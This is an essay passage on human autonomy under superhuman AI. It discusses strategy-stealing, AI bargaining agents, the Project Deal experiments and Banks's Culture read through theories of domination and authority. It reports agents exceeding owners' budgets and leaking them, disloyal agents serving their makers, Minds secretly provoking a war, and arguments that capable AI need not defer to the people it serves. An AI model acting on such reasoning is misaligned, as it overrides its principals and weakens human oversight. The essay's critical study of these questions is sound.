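Kulveit and colleagues suggested AI delegates for people who would be too slow to defend their own interests. In the most direct version, every person has an AI system that negotiates, votes or plans on their behalf, however many other superhuman systems there are. This might preserve people's influence without slowing anything down. It is less clear that it would preserve their autonomy, because a representative can win a good deal for someone who had no say in it.

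### Copying the winning strategy

The main theoretical argument appears in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). Suppose unaligned AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each will end up with the same amount, and people will keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

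It depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the distant future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous one that would gain them about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later how to use the influence, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" means copying. If an unaligned AI system gets rich by trading shares, an aligned one can make the same trades and put the money in its owner's account.

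Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to serve as a default while people look for ways it could fail, though he doesn't think it is strictly true. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority.

Even if the assumption holds, people would keep only the shares they start with, so someone who owns nothing when superhuman AI arrives would have no share to keep.

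### Eleven exceptions

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He wrote about influence, and the last column of the table adds what each failure would mean for autonomy.

| Exception | Why people might lose influence | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can't build AI systems that share their goals | Severe: nobody has a faithful representative |
| Change between generations | People can't ensure that their descendants share their values | Small, if each generation chooses its own values |
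| Badly aligned institutions | Organisations that chase simple targets may outcompete others | People may have to live by those targets |
| Human fragility | A hostile AI system can threaten a plague that wouldn't hurt it | People may have to live in shelters |
| Persuasion as an attack | Rivals can change what a person wants instead of defeating her AI system | Direct |
| Unequal persuasion | Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle values | Direct |
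| Threats in bargaining | A group with 1% can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half | Mostly indirect, through lost resources |
| Recklessness | Cautious people won't copy a gamble that could kill everyone | Mostly indirect |
| Easier coordination | AI systems with explicit goals may combine them more easily than people can | People may have to pool their decisions |
| Simulations | Some civilisations like ours may be simulated, with unclear effects | Unclear |
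| Other preferences | People spend resources on living well, while an AI system invests everything | Keeping up may mean giving up the life one wants |

Christiano considers alignment the most important exception. If people solve it, the two kinds of persuasion seem the most dangerous to autonomy. When a representative pursues whatever its owner wants, everyone else has a reason to change what the owner wants. Christiano says people could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but he doubts that they would accept this. Those who did would keep their influence but give up much of ordinary life.

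People's other preferences create a similar trade-off. If people invest only a tenth of their 99% in future influence and the AI systems invest all of their 1%, the AI systems will make about 9% of the total investment. People could prevent this by living more frugally, or the majority could tax savers.

Christiano suggests lotteries that concentrate people's influence in a few hands as one remedy for poor coordination. If a thousand people with equal shares hold a lottery, each one's expected influence stays the same, but 999 of them end up with none. They could agree beforehand on what the winner may do, but most of them would still lose autonomy because they would depend on someone else to keep that agreement.

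### The price of a party

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) describes how personal representatives could work from day to day. Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle disputes privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. They seldom do, because somebody has to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier thinks AI agents could do all this for almost nothing. An agent would have details of its owner's preferences, such as tolerating loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

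Suppose Sam wants to play loud music until 2 a.m. on a Saturday, which is worth £120 to him. His four neighbours would put up with it for £5, £10, £15 and £60, the last of whom has a newborn baby. Their total is £90, so Sam's agent could pay them £100 between them and everyone would be better off. If Sam had to knock on four doors and haggle, the trouble might outweigh the £30 gain. Towns therefore tend to ban everyone from playing late music on any night.

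On a Sunday the neighbours would want £180 because they have work the next morning, so there would be no party. But this assumes the neighbours start with a right to quiet. If Sam had a right to make noise, the neighbours would have to pay him at least £120 to stop, and they might not have the money.

| | Neighbours would accept | Neighbours could pay | Result if they have a right to quiet | Result if Sam has a right to noise |
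|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | £90 | £60 | Sam pays and has his party | Sam has his party for free |
| Sunday | £180 | £100 | No party | Sam has his party for free |

If the neighbours were rich enough to pay £150, they would be able to sleep on Sunday under either rule. Krier recognises that wealth affects the result and calls the starting rights a constitutional choice, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics. He would also let agents settle some community questions by equal votes instead of money. Somebody would have to decide which questions those are, and if Sunday noise weren't one of them, poor neighbours could still lose sleep where richer ones would not.

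A neighbour might also hold out for £500. Krier suggests that neighbours privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turn these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that neighbours would do best to be honest, because everyone would receive the same price and an exaggerated figure could make the deal fail. In the example, however, a common price would have to be £60 each to satisfy the baby's mother, or £240 in total, so Sam would cancel the party even though it was worth more to him than the total of his neighbours' minimums. If each neighbour received her own figure instead, the mother could claim £80 and still get it.

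Krier's other remedy is to charge people who keep naming very high prices a fee based on those prices. That would discourage bluffing, but a mother who really can't bear the noise would also have to pay the fee to refuse.

### When one side has the better agent

Strategy-stealing requires people's AI systems to be as capable as their rivals'. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows what can happen when they aren't. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then negotiated without asking anyone to approve a deal. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

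Anthropic ran three more markets for comparison. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

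The people who did worse barely noticed, if at all. On a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest score, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They had seen the results of all four markets before rating the deals, a comparison that ordinary customers wouldn't have. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the survey may have missed a difference that some of them sensed.

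*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found this disadvantage in simulations where nine models bargained over real products, from electronics to houses. Compared with deals between two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers with the weaker agent paid 1–2% more, and sellers with the weaker agent received 7–14% less. Some agents also ignored their owners' limits. The small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Agents also tended to bargain less hard when their buyer had more money, and some told the seller the buyer's budget.

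These models are well behind those of late 2026. Newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but the gap between good and better agents could remain. Krier expects agents to become cheap and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Unlike phones, though, negotiating agents compete with each other, and having a slightly worse one costs its user money. Krier also proposes publicly funded agents for the poor, similar to public defenders. To protect people in a negotiation, these agents would have to be about as good as the ones they faced, which would cost much more than providing a basic service.

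People's instructions to their agents made surprisingly little difference in Project Deal. Those who asked for tough bargaining got no reliable advantage, although the agents followed other instructions well, including a request to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found in *Agentic Interactions* that results depended heavily on who had written an agent's instructions, and varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. They see skill at instructing an agent, which they call "machine fluency", as a possible new source of inequality (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Agentic interactions*, 2025).

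People who send an agent can also get worse offers. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human offered about 3.2 points to others labelled as human, but 2.5 to players labelled as an AI acting for a person. This penalty might disappear if everyone sent an agent.

### Agents that also serve someone else

Sam's neighbour might use a free agent from a company that earns a commission on every party it helps to arrange. The agent could settle for £60 when Sam would have paid £85, and the neighbour would never know. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may also serve. If millions of people used the same company's agent, the company could slightly skew all their bargains, giving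 it far more power than any one user has.

Krier therefore wants agents to answer to their users, within limits set by law and by the terms of service that users accept. He relies mainly on competition to keep the agents loyal. If switching is almost effortless, he argues, people will quickly identify and abandon disloyal agents.

Project Deal gives a reason to doubt this. If people can't tell that their agent got $38 for a bike that could have fetched $65, they won't switch. The agents in that experiment were merely weak, while a disloyal one would have a motive to hide its failures. An agent that has spent ten years learning someone's habits would also be hard to replace, unless she could take its knowledge of her to a competitor. Krier says users should control this profile, which would make switching easier if the law also required companies to make it portable.

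Independent testers could make competition work better by running the same dispute with different companies' agents, as Anthropic did, and publishing who got what. A law could also ban commissions from the other side, as some countries do for financial advisers.

Even loyal agents could make markets worse in some ways. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching and bargaining easier, but also to cause congestion and make prices less transparent. If applying for a flat takes no effort, every agent may apply for every flat. The economists consider the net effect on people's welfare an open question.

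### Wishes nobody has formed yet

The mother in the example has probably never thought about what a quiet night is worth to her, so her agent has to estimate a figure, perhaps from her messages, her sleep records and what similar people have accepted. If Sam had knocked on her door, she might have liked him and let him have his party for nothing, or learned that he held one every week and refused at any price. She would have formed her wish by dealing with him. The agent's estimate of £60 replaces that process, even if it accurately predicts the wish she would have formed.

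Slides by Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) count forming preferences as one of the tasks people do when they use a market. The slides also mention an objection from the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's essay on buying envelopes, that some people enjoy the errand. An agent could leave such errands to its owner, but it would first have to know which ones she valued.

In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The purchase matched his taste, but he didn't need a second one. A longer interview would have prevented this mistake, though it wouldn't help much with wishes he hadn't formed yet.

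An agent can also bargain in a way its owner wouldn't. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions out of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, though the total gains could look similar. An owner who checked only her balance might never learn that her agent had accepted offers she would have rejected.

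Agents can shape their owners' wishes as well as guess them. If the mother's agent tells her that most parents accept £50, £60 will seem generous. A company that trained agents to maximise their owners' satisfaction would reward this, because lowering expectations is often easier than getting a better deal.

In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer offers someone a lower premium if she lets her representative discourage her from buying sugary food. She might welcome the help, just as people set alarm clocks to make themselves get up. But her representative would then be working partly to change her behaviour, and the insurer would be paying for this through the discount. If the premium for refusing rose every year, eventually only rich people could afford to refuse.

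### Deals too complicated to follow

The mother's agent might combine the bargain over the party with dozens of others. It could accept two noisy Saturdays in exchange for a parking space, then trade the space for cheaper electricity. She would see only that she was £11 a month better off. If she insisted on understanding every step, her agent would miss most of these deals.

People seem to want more control than this, even when it costs them money. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game an AI adviser recommended moves, in another an AI coach commented on the player's plans, and in a third players could let an AI delegate move for them but couldn't veto its choice. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser again and only 19% the delegate.

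Yet only the delegate showed any sign of raising the group's total gains, by about 8 percentage points from a baseline of 54% of the maximum. After a correction for testing several kinds of AI help, even that increase could have been due to chance. The same model powered all three kinds of help, but players with an adviser often changed or ignored its proposals and went back to cautious trades. They had only 60 seconds a turn and spent about ten of those waiting for the AI, so people with more time might have made better use of the advice.

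The researchers call this interference a "human filter". It reduced what people earned, but a player who trades chips one for one because it feels fair may be getting what she wants. The experiment measured gains only in money, so it couldn't count fairness.

The commenter Wei Dai raised the same conflict in a reply to Christiano. Dai argued that an AI system that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, especially if hostile AI systems are ready to exploit those mistakes. And if it used only strategies its owner understood, it couldn't copy the subtlest ones its rivals use. Christiano replied that a representative should serve what its owner would want on reflection. The owner wouldn't have to tell it which company to start, for example. It would make her money, by methods she might not understand, and make sure she stayed in control of the profits.

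Christiano also wrote that if a system that understood people well enough decided not to defer to the person it represents, it should be right on average. Another commenter objected that the person she is now might disagree with the person she would be after reflection, and be unhappy with what the system did. Being right on average may be a good reason to trust the system with her money, but it doesn't preserve her autonomy. Parents may be right on average about what their teenage daughter will later wish she had done, but she still isn't governing her own life if they decide everything for her.

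She might keep more control by setting limits in advance, such as never selling her sleep on a Sunday. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest letting people veto a delegate's action within a short period. But she couldn't review hundreds of deals a day, and if her agent chose which ones to show her, it would control what she could object to. A second agent from another company could choose instead, as long as it didn't overlook the same problems as the first.

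### Lawyers and politicians

People already rely on representatives they can't fully supervise. A lawyer may have to guess what a client wants, talk her into wanting something else and settle on terms she doesn't understand. Members of parliament vote on hundreds of questions their voters have never considered. Few people think hiring a lawyer destroys someone's autonomy, and a person without one usually has less control over a court case.

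This is a strong reply, and in some respects an AI agent could do better. Krier points out that a politician can't truly represent thousands of different people, whereas a personal agent represents only one. An agent is also easier to test than a human representative. According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions* (2025), the car-bargaining experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, an AI agent's objective is opaque, but its owner can learn about it by testing the agent. She can run the same negotiation a hundred times with different instructions, which a human lawyer would not agree to do.

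But the notes also say that money, pride and status motivate human agents. Clients understand these motives, and the law can use them by fining a dishonest lawyer or ending her career. An AI agent has no career to lose, so the law would have to punish the company behind it, and the client would first have to discover that something was wrong. A client who suspects her lawyer can ask another lawyer to read the file, but no human could check a superhuman agent's work, so a client who suspected her AI agent would have to rely on another AI system.

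Lawyers also differ from one another more than copies of a model do. A lawyer who habitually settles too early harms only her own clients, while the same habit in the most popular agent would harm millions of people. Professional rules generally forbid a lawyer to represent both sides of a dispute. But Sam and his neighbours might all use agents built on the same model without knowing it, and the company that trained the model could influence both sides of a dispute between them.

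A lawyer usually handles one part of a client's life, such as a divorce or a house purchase, and the client still makes her other decisions herself. A personal agent could make nearly all of her decisions, so she would get less practice using the judgement she needs to instruct it or to notice when it has misjudged her.

Personal agents differ from politicians in their effect on public debate. Members of parliament have to defend their votes in front of opponents, and voters who listen may change their minds. Krier imagines agents that deliberate on policy for their owners all year round. Such agents could represent people's existing views far more precisely than an election does. But if the agents did all the arguing, their owners would have fewer occasions to hear each other's reasons. A town could ask its agents to report the main arguments and then let residents vote on the noise rules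 themselves, though the decision would take longer.

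## Banks's Culture and the freedom of people who are ruled well

The AI systems in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels have aims of their own, unlike a personal representative, which starts from what its owner wants. They run nearly everything and treat people extremely well. Banks, a Scottish novelist, began the series with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 and explained the society behind it in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay posted to an internet newsgroup. The Culture has no poverty, disease or exploitation, so if people there lack freedom, bad treatment isn't the reason, which makes the Culture a good test of whether being ruled well is enough to make people free.

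### Life among the Minds

About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, most of them on Orbitals, which are artificial rings some three million kilometres across. An AI called a Hub sits at the centre of each ring and runs its transport, factories and communications. Many Hubs and all starship AIs are Minds, the most powerful AI systems in the Culture. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the Minds govern the worlds where people live. Ships don't need people to run them, and Banks describes the status of those on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

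In the Culture, nobody has to work, and there are no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties and find sarcastic articles about themselves on the information network. A murderer is offered treatment, and a drone follows him for life to make sure he never kills again.

In the Culture, anyone may call a referendum on any issue, and each human or machine it affects has one vote. A Hub or another machine then usually carries out the result, while people take turns as liaison officers. Votes count for less on ships. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

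The Minds don't always agree. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority, known as the Peace faction, declared itself neutral, and millions of its ships and hundreds of its Orbitals still keep apart from the rest of the Culture.

Minds restrain one another mainly through reputation. In the novel *Excession* (1996), one ship reads people's minds without permission, and the other ships shun it and give it an obscene nickname. But reputation restrains only conduct that others know about. In the same novel, several Minds secretly help provoke a war with a cruel species to give the Culture an excuse to subdue it.

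Banks thought a planned economy could be better than a market, but only if citizens took a decisive part in setting its goals and designing its plans. People in the Culture probably don't. They can vote for more parkland, but if the Hub replies that this would ruin the drainage for ten years, they would need another machine to check that. Banks might answer that the Culture has gone beyond planning, because it is rich enough to give people nearly anything they ask for.

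The hero of *Consider Phlebas*, Horza, fights against the Culture and distrusts its machines. According to Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011), the story gradually undermines his prejudices until he realises he has been on the wrong side. But Horza could be wrong about the Minds' intentions and still be right that they are in charge of the Culture.

### A master who never gives an order

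The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that people living with a friendly superintelligence would still have a master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps. People should want to be free, so they should want nothing to dominate them. Even a friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist.

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. For Pettit, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person subject to it can't control it, even if it is kindly meant. Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse ridden on a loose rein, which goes where it likes only because the rider lets it.

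Suppose Lena, who lives on an Orbital, wants to climb a cliff without the drone that would catch her if she fell. The Hub advises against it, she insists, and it lets her go. Many people would call her free because nobody stopped her. Pettit would also ask whether the Hub could have kept her at home if it had wanted to. If it could, and she could have done nothing about it, then she needed its permission to climb.

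Sparrow considers several ways to avoid this problem. A friendly AI might interfere only for people's own good, but he replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might consult people before acting, as a good government does, but citizens can ultimately overthrow their government, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. Its designers might make it incapable of wanting to act against human interests, but he doubts they could, and he isn't sure such a machine would count as an agent.

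He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He thinks everyone would fail it, because nobody could meet a superintelligence as an equal.

People might object to a kind master because he could turn cruel. The Culture has lasted about nine thousand years, which makes such a change less likely, though a hostile AI system could behave well for a long time while it prepared to take over. They might also object because they would feel they had to please him. If Lena stopped complaining about the Hub's decisions for fear it would refuse her next climb, she would be less free even if it had never refused her anything.

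Suppose neither is true, and Lena is as rude to the Hub as she likes and has no reason to fear it. All that remains is that the Hub could stop her. This seems a real loss, because it makes her freedom depend on somebody else's character. But Sparrow also has to show that the loss outweighs everything the Hub does for her, including a healthy life of nearly four centuries, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

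### Would people also want God not to exist?

Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him. If domination is always bad, people should hope that he doesn't exist, even if he is perfectly good. Anyone who would welcome a good God must therefore reject a step in the argument.

Luck rejects the first step. He imagines a friendly AI that helps people become rich and decadent. They then decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. If the AI can never act against human interests, people destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but otherwise it stops them. The second future is better, although people have a master in it. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a good agent being able to stop them for the right reasons. He calls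 this optimal freedom, as opposed to maximal freedom.

Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would damage the care and intimacy that children need. But children usually outgrow their parents' control, while people in the Culture will never catch up with the Minds. Luck himself notes that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are.

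His story about the aliens supports stopping people from harming others, but it gives the Hub much less reason to interfere with Lena, who risks only her own life. The comparison with God is also incomplete, because God is good by definition in Luck's argument, while the people who build an AI system might be wrong to think they have made it good. Being able to overrule it would let them recover from that mistake. Luck doesn't claim to be confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

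Still, he has found an unavoidable problem with Sparrow's view. If people can always overrule their AI systems, they can do so even when they are about to commit an atrocity. A constitution can make them wait or require a larger majority, but if it leaves the final decision to them, it can't guarantee that they will decide well.

### Many Minds and an open door

Sparrow and Luck discuss a single superintelligence, whereas Lena lives among many and can leave. Whether this makes her free depends on who controls her ability to leave. *Digital Domination* (2025) cites Pettit's remark that open doors aren't enough for freedom if a doorkeeper can close, jam or hide them with little difficulty or penalty.

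| Way out | What it costs | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Move to another Orbital or ship | Very little, and up to a tenth of citizens may be travelling at any time | The Minds that carry and receive travellers |
| Break away with a whole habitat, as the Peace faction did | The protection of the majority | The Mind that runs the habitat, or a stronger majority |
| Join another civilisation | All access to the Culture's technology | Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations |

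Contact supervises people who leave the Culture so that they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals, and it may interfere later. This is reasonable because some of them want to become emperors, but it also means that people who renounce the Culture remain subject to its power.

A Mind could block any choice Lena makes, but other Minds might shun it for doing so. If her Hub refused to let her board a ship, they would probably hear of it, and the Hub could end up as friendless as the ship that reads minds. Luck notes that, for Pettit, freedom from domination comes in degrees. Because a community of Minds discourages its members from interfering, it leaves Lena less dominated than a single Mind would.

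A citizen of the Culture still depends on others to protect her. A slave whose neighbours disapprove of cruelty is safer than one whose neighbours don't care, but he remains a slave, because he can't make the neighbours act. *Digital Domination* uses Pettit's term "antipower" for what he lacks, which is power of his own over those who govern him.

Ordinary citizens depend on their neighbours too, since a majority could turn on any of them. But a citizen can join others to form a new majority, and his fellow citizens usually need his work or taxes. People in the Culture can also join together, but they would probably still need some Minds on their side, and the Minds don't need their work.

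This also makes the right to leave weaker than it looks. Employers treat a worker better when he can choose between ten of them, because each loses his labor if he goes. A Mind can run its ship with nobody aboard, so it loses only company and reputation when Lena leaves. Her leaving puts pressure on the Mind only if it or its peers care about her.

Easy movement can still reveal a problem that nobody has complained about. Banks notes that people in the Culture can change sex in about a year, so if society treated one sex better, more and more people would choose it, and the imbalance would show. Similarly, if people steadily left one Hub's Orbital for others, the other Minds would have reason to ask why.

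But people can't discover a fault that all Hubs share by moving between them. Other AIs design the Culture's AIs within common limits, and a machine that turns out badly must choose between redesign, a smaller role and a restricted exile. This presumably keeps dangerous Minds away from people, but it might also exclude a Mind whose only oddity was believing that people should be able to switch Minds off. Lena could then choose among many Minds, but none of them would want to give up its power over her.

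### Raz's case for obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a reason to think that a master of this kind could be legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must help people do what they already have reason to do.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions. Suppose an instructor orders a diver to wait at five metres for three minutes before surfacing. The diver wants to avoid decompression sickness, and the instructor knows more about it than she does.

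- She must do better at acting on her own reasons by following the order than by relying on her own judgement. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
- Acting on the right reasons must matter more here than deciding for herself. This is true of decompression but might not be true of choosing a husband.
- The order must come from the instructor's attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to her. An order that he gave only to suit his lunch plans would fail.

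If the order meets these conditions, it gives her a reason to wait and also a reason not to act on her own arguments for surfacing now. She benefits from the instructor's knowledge only if she doesn't reconsider whether to wait every time she feels fine.

Raz thinks a person who obeys an instructor remains self-reliant if she used her own judgement to recognise that the instructor was worth obeying. He concludes that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they would obey a legitimate one only by luck.

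Kirby points out that other parts of Raz's work seem to drop the requirement that citizens be able to recognise a legitimate authority. Raz also wants to allow a government to act on true beliefs about the good life, even when some citizens have false ones. Kirby argues that Raz must choose whether to keep the requirement. If he keeps it, obeying a legitimate authority is compatible with self-reliance, but the government can't rule people who reasonably fail to recognise its authority. If he drops it, the government can rule those people, but they are no longer relying on themselves.

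The difficulty is greater under the Minds. Lena can check her Hub's weather forecasts, but she can hardly check whether the Culture was right to fight the Idirans, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Placani (2021) doubts that, even in ordinary cases, people can meet Raz's requirement to know who has legitimate authority.

Having several Minds fits Raz's account well in one respect, because authority on his account depends on the person and the subject. Lena might have reason to obey one Mind about climbing and another about medicine, while her neighbour has reason to obey neither. *Authority and Expertise* concludes from this that if different citizens have reason to follow different human experts, no expert has authority over everyone. That works well for personal choices, but an Orbital can have only one climate, and somebody has to set it even if the residents trust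 different Minds.

### When a person should overrule an AI system

Raz's first condition becomes very demanding once the adviser is much better than the person. Suppose Lena answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, an AI system answers correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32% of questions, with the AI right on 28.5% and Lena right on 3.5%, so the AI is right in 89% of their disagreements. If she wants correct answers, she should always obey it.

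If Lena adds a second AI system that is equally good and makes independent errors, she can help by choosing between the two when they disagree. They disagree on 9.5% of questions, and each is then equally likely to be right. A coin toss would pick the better answer half the time, but Lena would pick it 70% of the time.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Lena alone | 70% |
| One AI system alone | 95% |
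| Two independent AI systems, with a coin toss when they disagree | 95% |
| Two independent AI systems, with Lena deciding when they disagree | 96.9% |
| Two AI systems that are wrong together on 4% of questions, with Lena deciding when they disagree | 95.4% |
| Two AI systems that make all the same errors | 95% |
| Three independent AI systems, by majority | 99.3% |

Lena cuts the share of wrong answers from 5% to 3.1%, a worthwhile improvement from somebody much less able than either adviser. But she contributes less the more the AI systems' errors overlap, and nothing if they make all the same errors. The errors of the models that Kim and colleagues tested did overlap. Assuming that she is right 70% of the time may also be too generous, because the questions left for her to settle would probably be the hardest.

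The last row of the table shows that a third AI system breaks ties far better than she does, and with three systems there are no ties left for her to break. Even when one of the three sides with her, the other two are right 89% of the time. So a person who has a say only because it improves the answers will lose it as soon as somebody installs another good, independent AI system.

Raz's second condition gives Lena a better reason to decide for herself. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points to her. Obeying one AI system is worth 95 points on average, and relying on herself is worth 70 plus whatever value she gets from making the decision. She should decide for herself if that value is above 25. It might be 2 when she chooses a pension and 60 when she chooses a partner. Some choices also have no right answer until she makes them, because what suits her depends partly on what she commits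 to.

She may be able to have both accuracy and the value of deciding for herself. If she hears the AI system's advice and then makes up her own mind, she can usually get most of the 95 points. Raz's account therefore gives an AI system good reason to advise on personal matters instead of giving orders, provided that she can still refuse the advice in practice.

### What makes the best adviser the boss?

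The philosopher David Estlund thinks that even a perfect record wouldn't settle who should rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some people know better than others what the law should be, but denies that this gives them authority. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

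Lena's roses would do better if she obeyed her sister, who is an excellent gardener. But her sister still has no right to order her to prune them, or to complain of disobedience if she doesn't. Darwall (2011) makes this kind of objection to Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, arguing that the benefits of obeying are the wrong kind of reason for authority.

Estlund debated this with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more power over policy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, and that this alone keeps their expertise from justifying rule over everyone. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that knowing best sounds like a much better reason to rule than being more numerous. He also suspected that Estlund's requirement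 of general acceptability came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that a majority also bosses people and said there can sometimes be a satisfactory answer to the question of what makes someone boss. He denied only that "because I know best" was one.

Superhuman AI systems would strengthen Caplan's side of the argument. Reasonable people can doubt an economist's expertise, but they could not reasonably doubt that a Mind can fly a ship after a few thousand years of seeing it done. *Political Authority and Expertise* notes that many political decisions are too complex for anyone to have robust expertise on them, but a Mind might have that expertise. Estlund's reply works better on questions of value. Residents can still disagree about whether they should prefer more parkland or more houses, however well a Hub predicts the effects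 of each.

His argument also gives people a reason to welcome disagreement among AI systems. Some Minds wanted to fight the Idirans and others didn't, so people could reasonably doubt either side, and neither side could claim the right to decide on the grounds that it plainly knew best. A vote was then an obvious way to settle the question. If every Mind had wanted war, a citizen who voted against it would have looked merely stubborn. Disagreement between Minds therefore helps protect people's claim to decide, even when they decide no better than a Mind would.

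*Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that power should serve the right purposes, work in the right way and be in the right hands. The more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that its authority comes from them. A Hub pervades almost every part of its residents' lives. Their referendums give it some authority, but the residents didn't design the Minds, and Banks mentions no vote to appoint one.

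### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, turns these arguments into six tests. He applies them to an arrangement much more cautious than the Culture, in which a single superintelligence has one limited job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must regularly renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

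| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding for one superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people accept the justification for its power? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is debatable |
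| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would remain in any version of the arrangement. He thinks institutions might repair only two failures, those of subsidiarity and resilience.

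Subsidiarity fails because the AI's job would keep growing. Legislatures that saw it do well would give it more work, each time by a democratic decision. In an emergency it might go beyond its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards. Many problems also cross any boundary set by law. Rost suggests boundaries that an independent body can enforce.

Such boundaries are hard to enforce even among people. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU regulation on collective action went too far, but they could only make the European Commission reconsider it. The Commission did not accept the objection, and said it withdrew the proposal because it lacked support among governments.

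The single AI is not resilient, because everything in its domain depends on it. Rost thinks several AI systems that check one another could solve this.

Legitimacy and non-domination are harder because political theorists have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they and their economists can see whether it has met its inflation target. Even a secretive bank can be required to answer questions in parliament. Rost argues that several safeguards would weaken together under a superintelligence, because people must be able to evaluate it before they can accept its reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions.

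Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from people from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, is an example of the first, because its developer kept its workings secret. Better access would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help people follow a superintelligence whose reasoning was beyond human minds. Rost thinks an AI limited to reasoning that people could follow would lose its advantage.

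This may be too pessimistic. Finding a good answer is often much harder than checking it. A Mind might search billions of possible railway timetables in ways that nobody could follow, but passengers could see that the one it chose had no clashes and got everyone home sooner. The Mind would keep much of its advantage while giving reasons that people could judge. This wouldn't work for a decision such as going to war, whose merits people can't check in advance.

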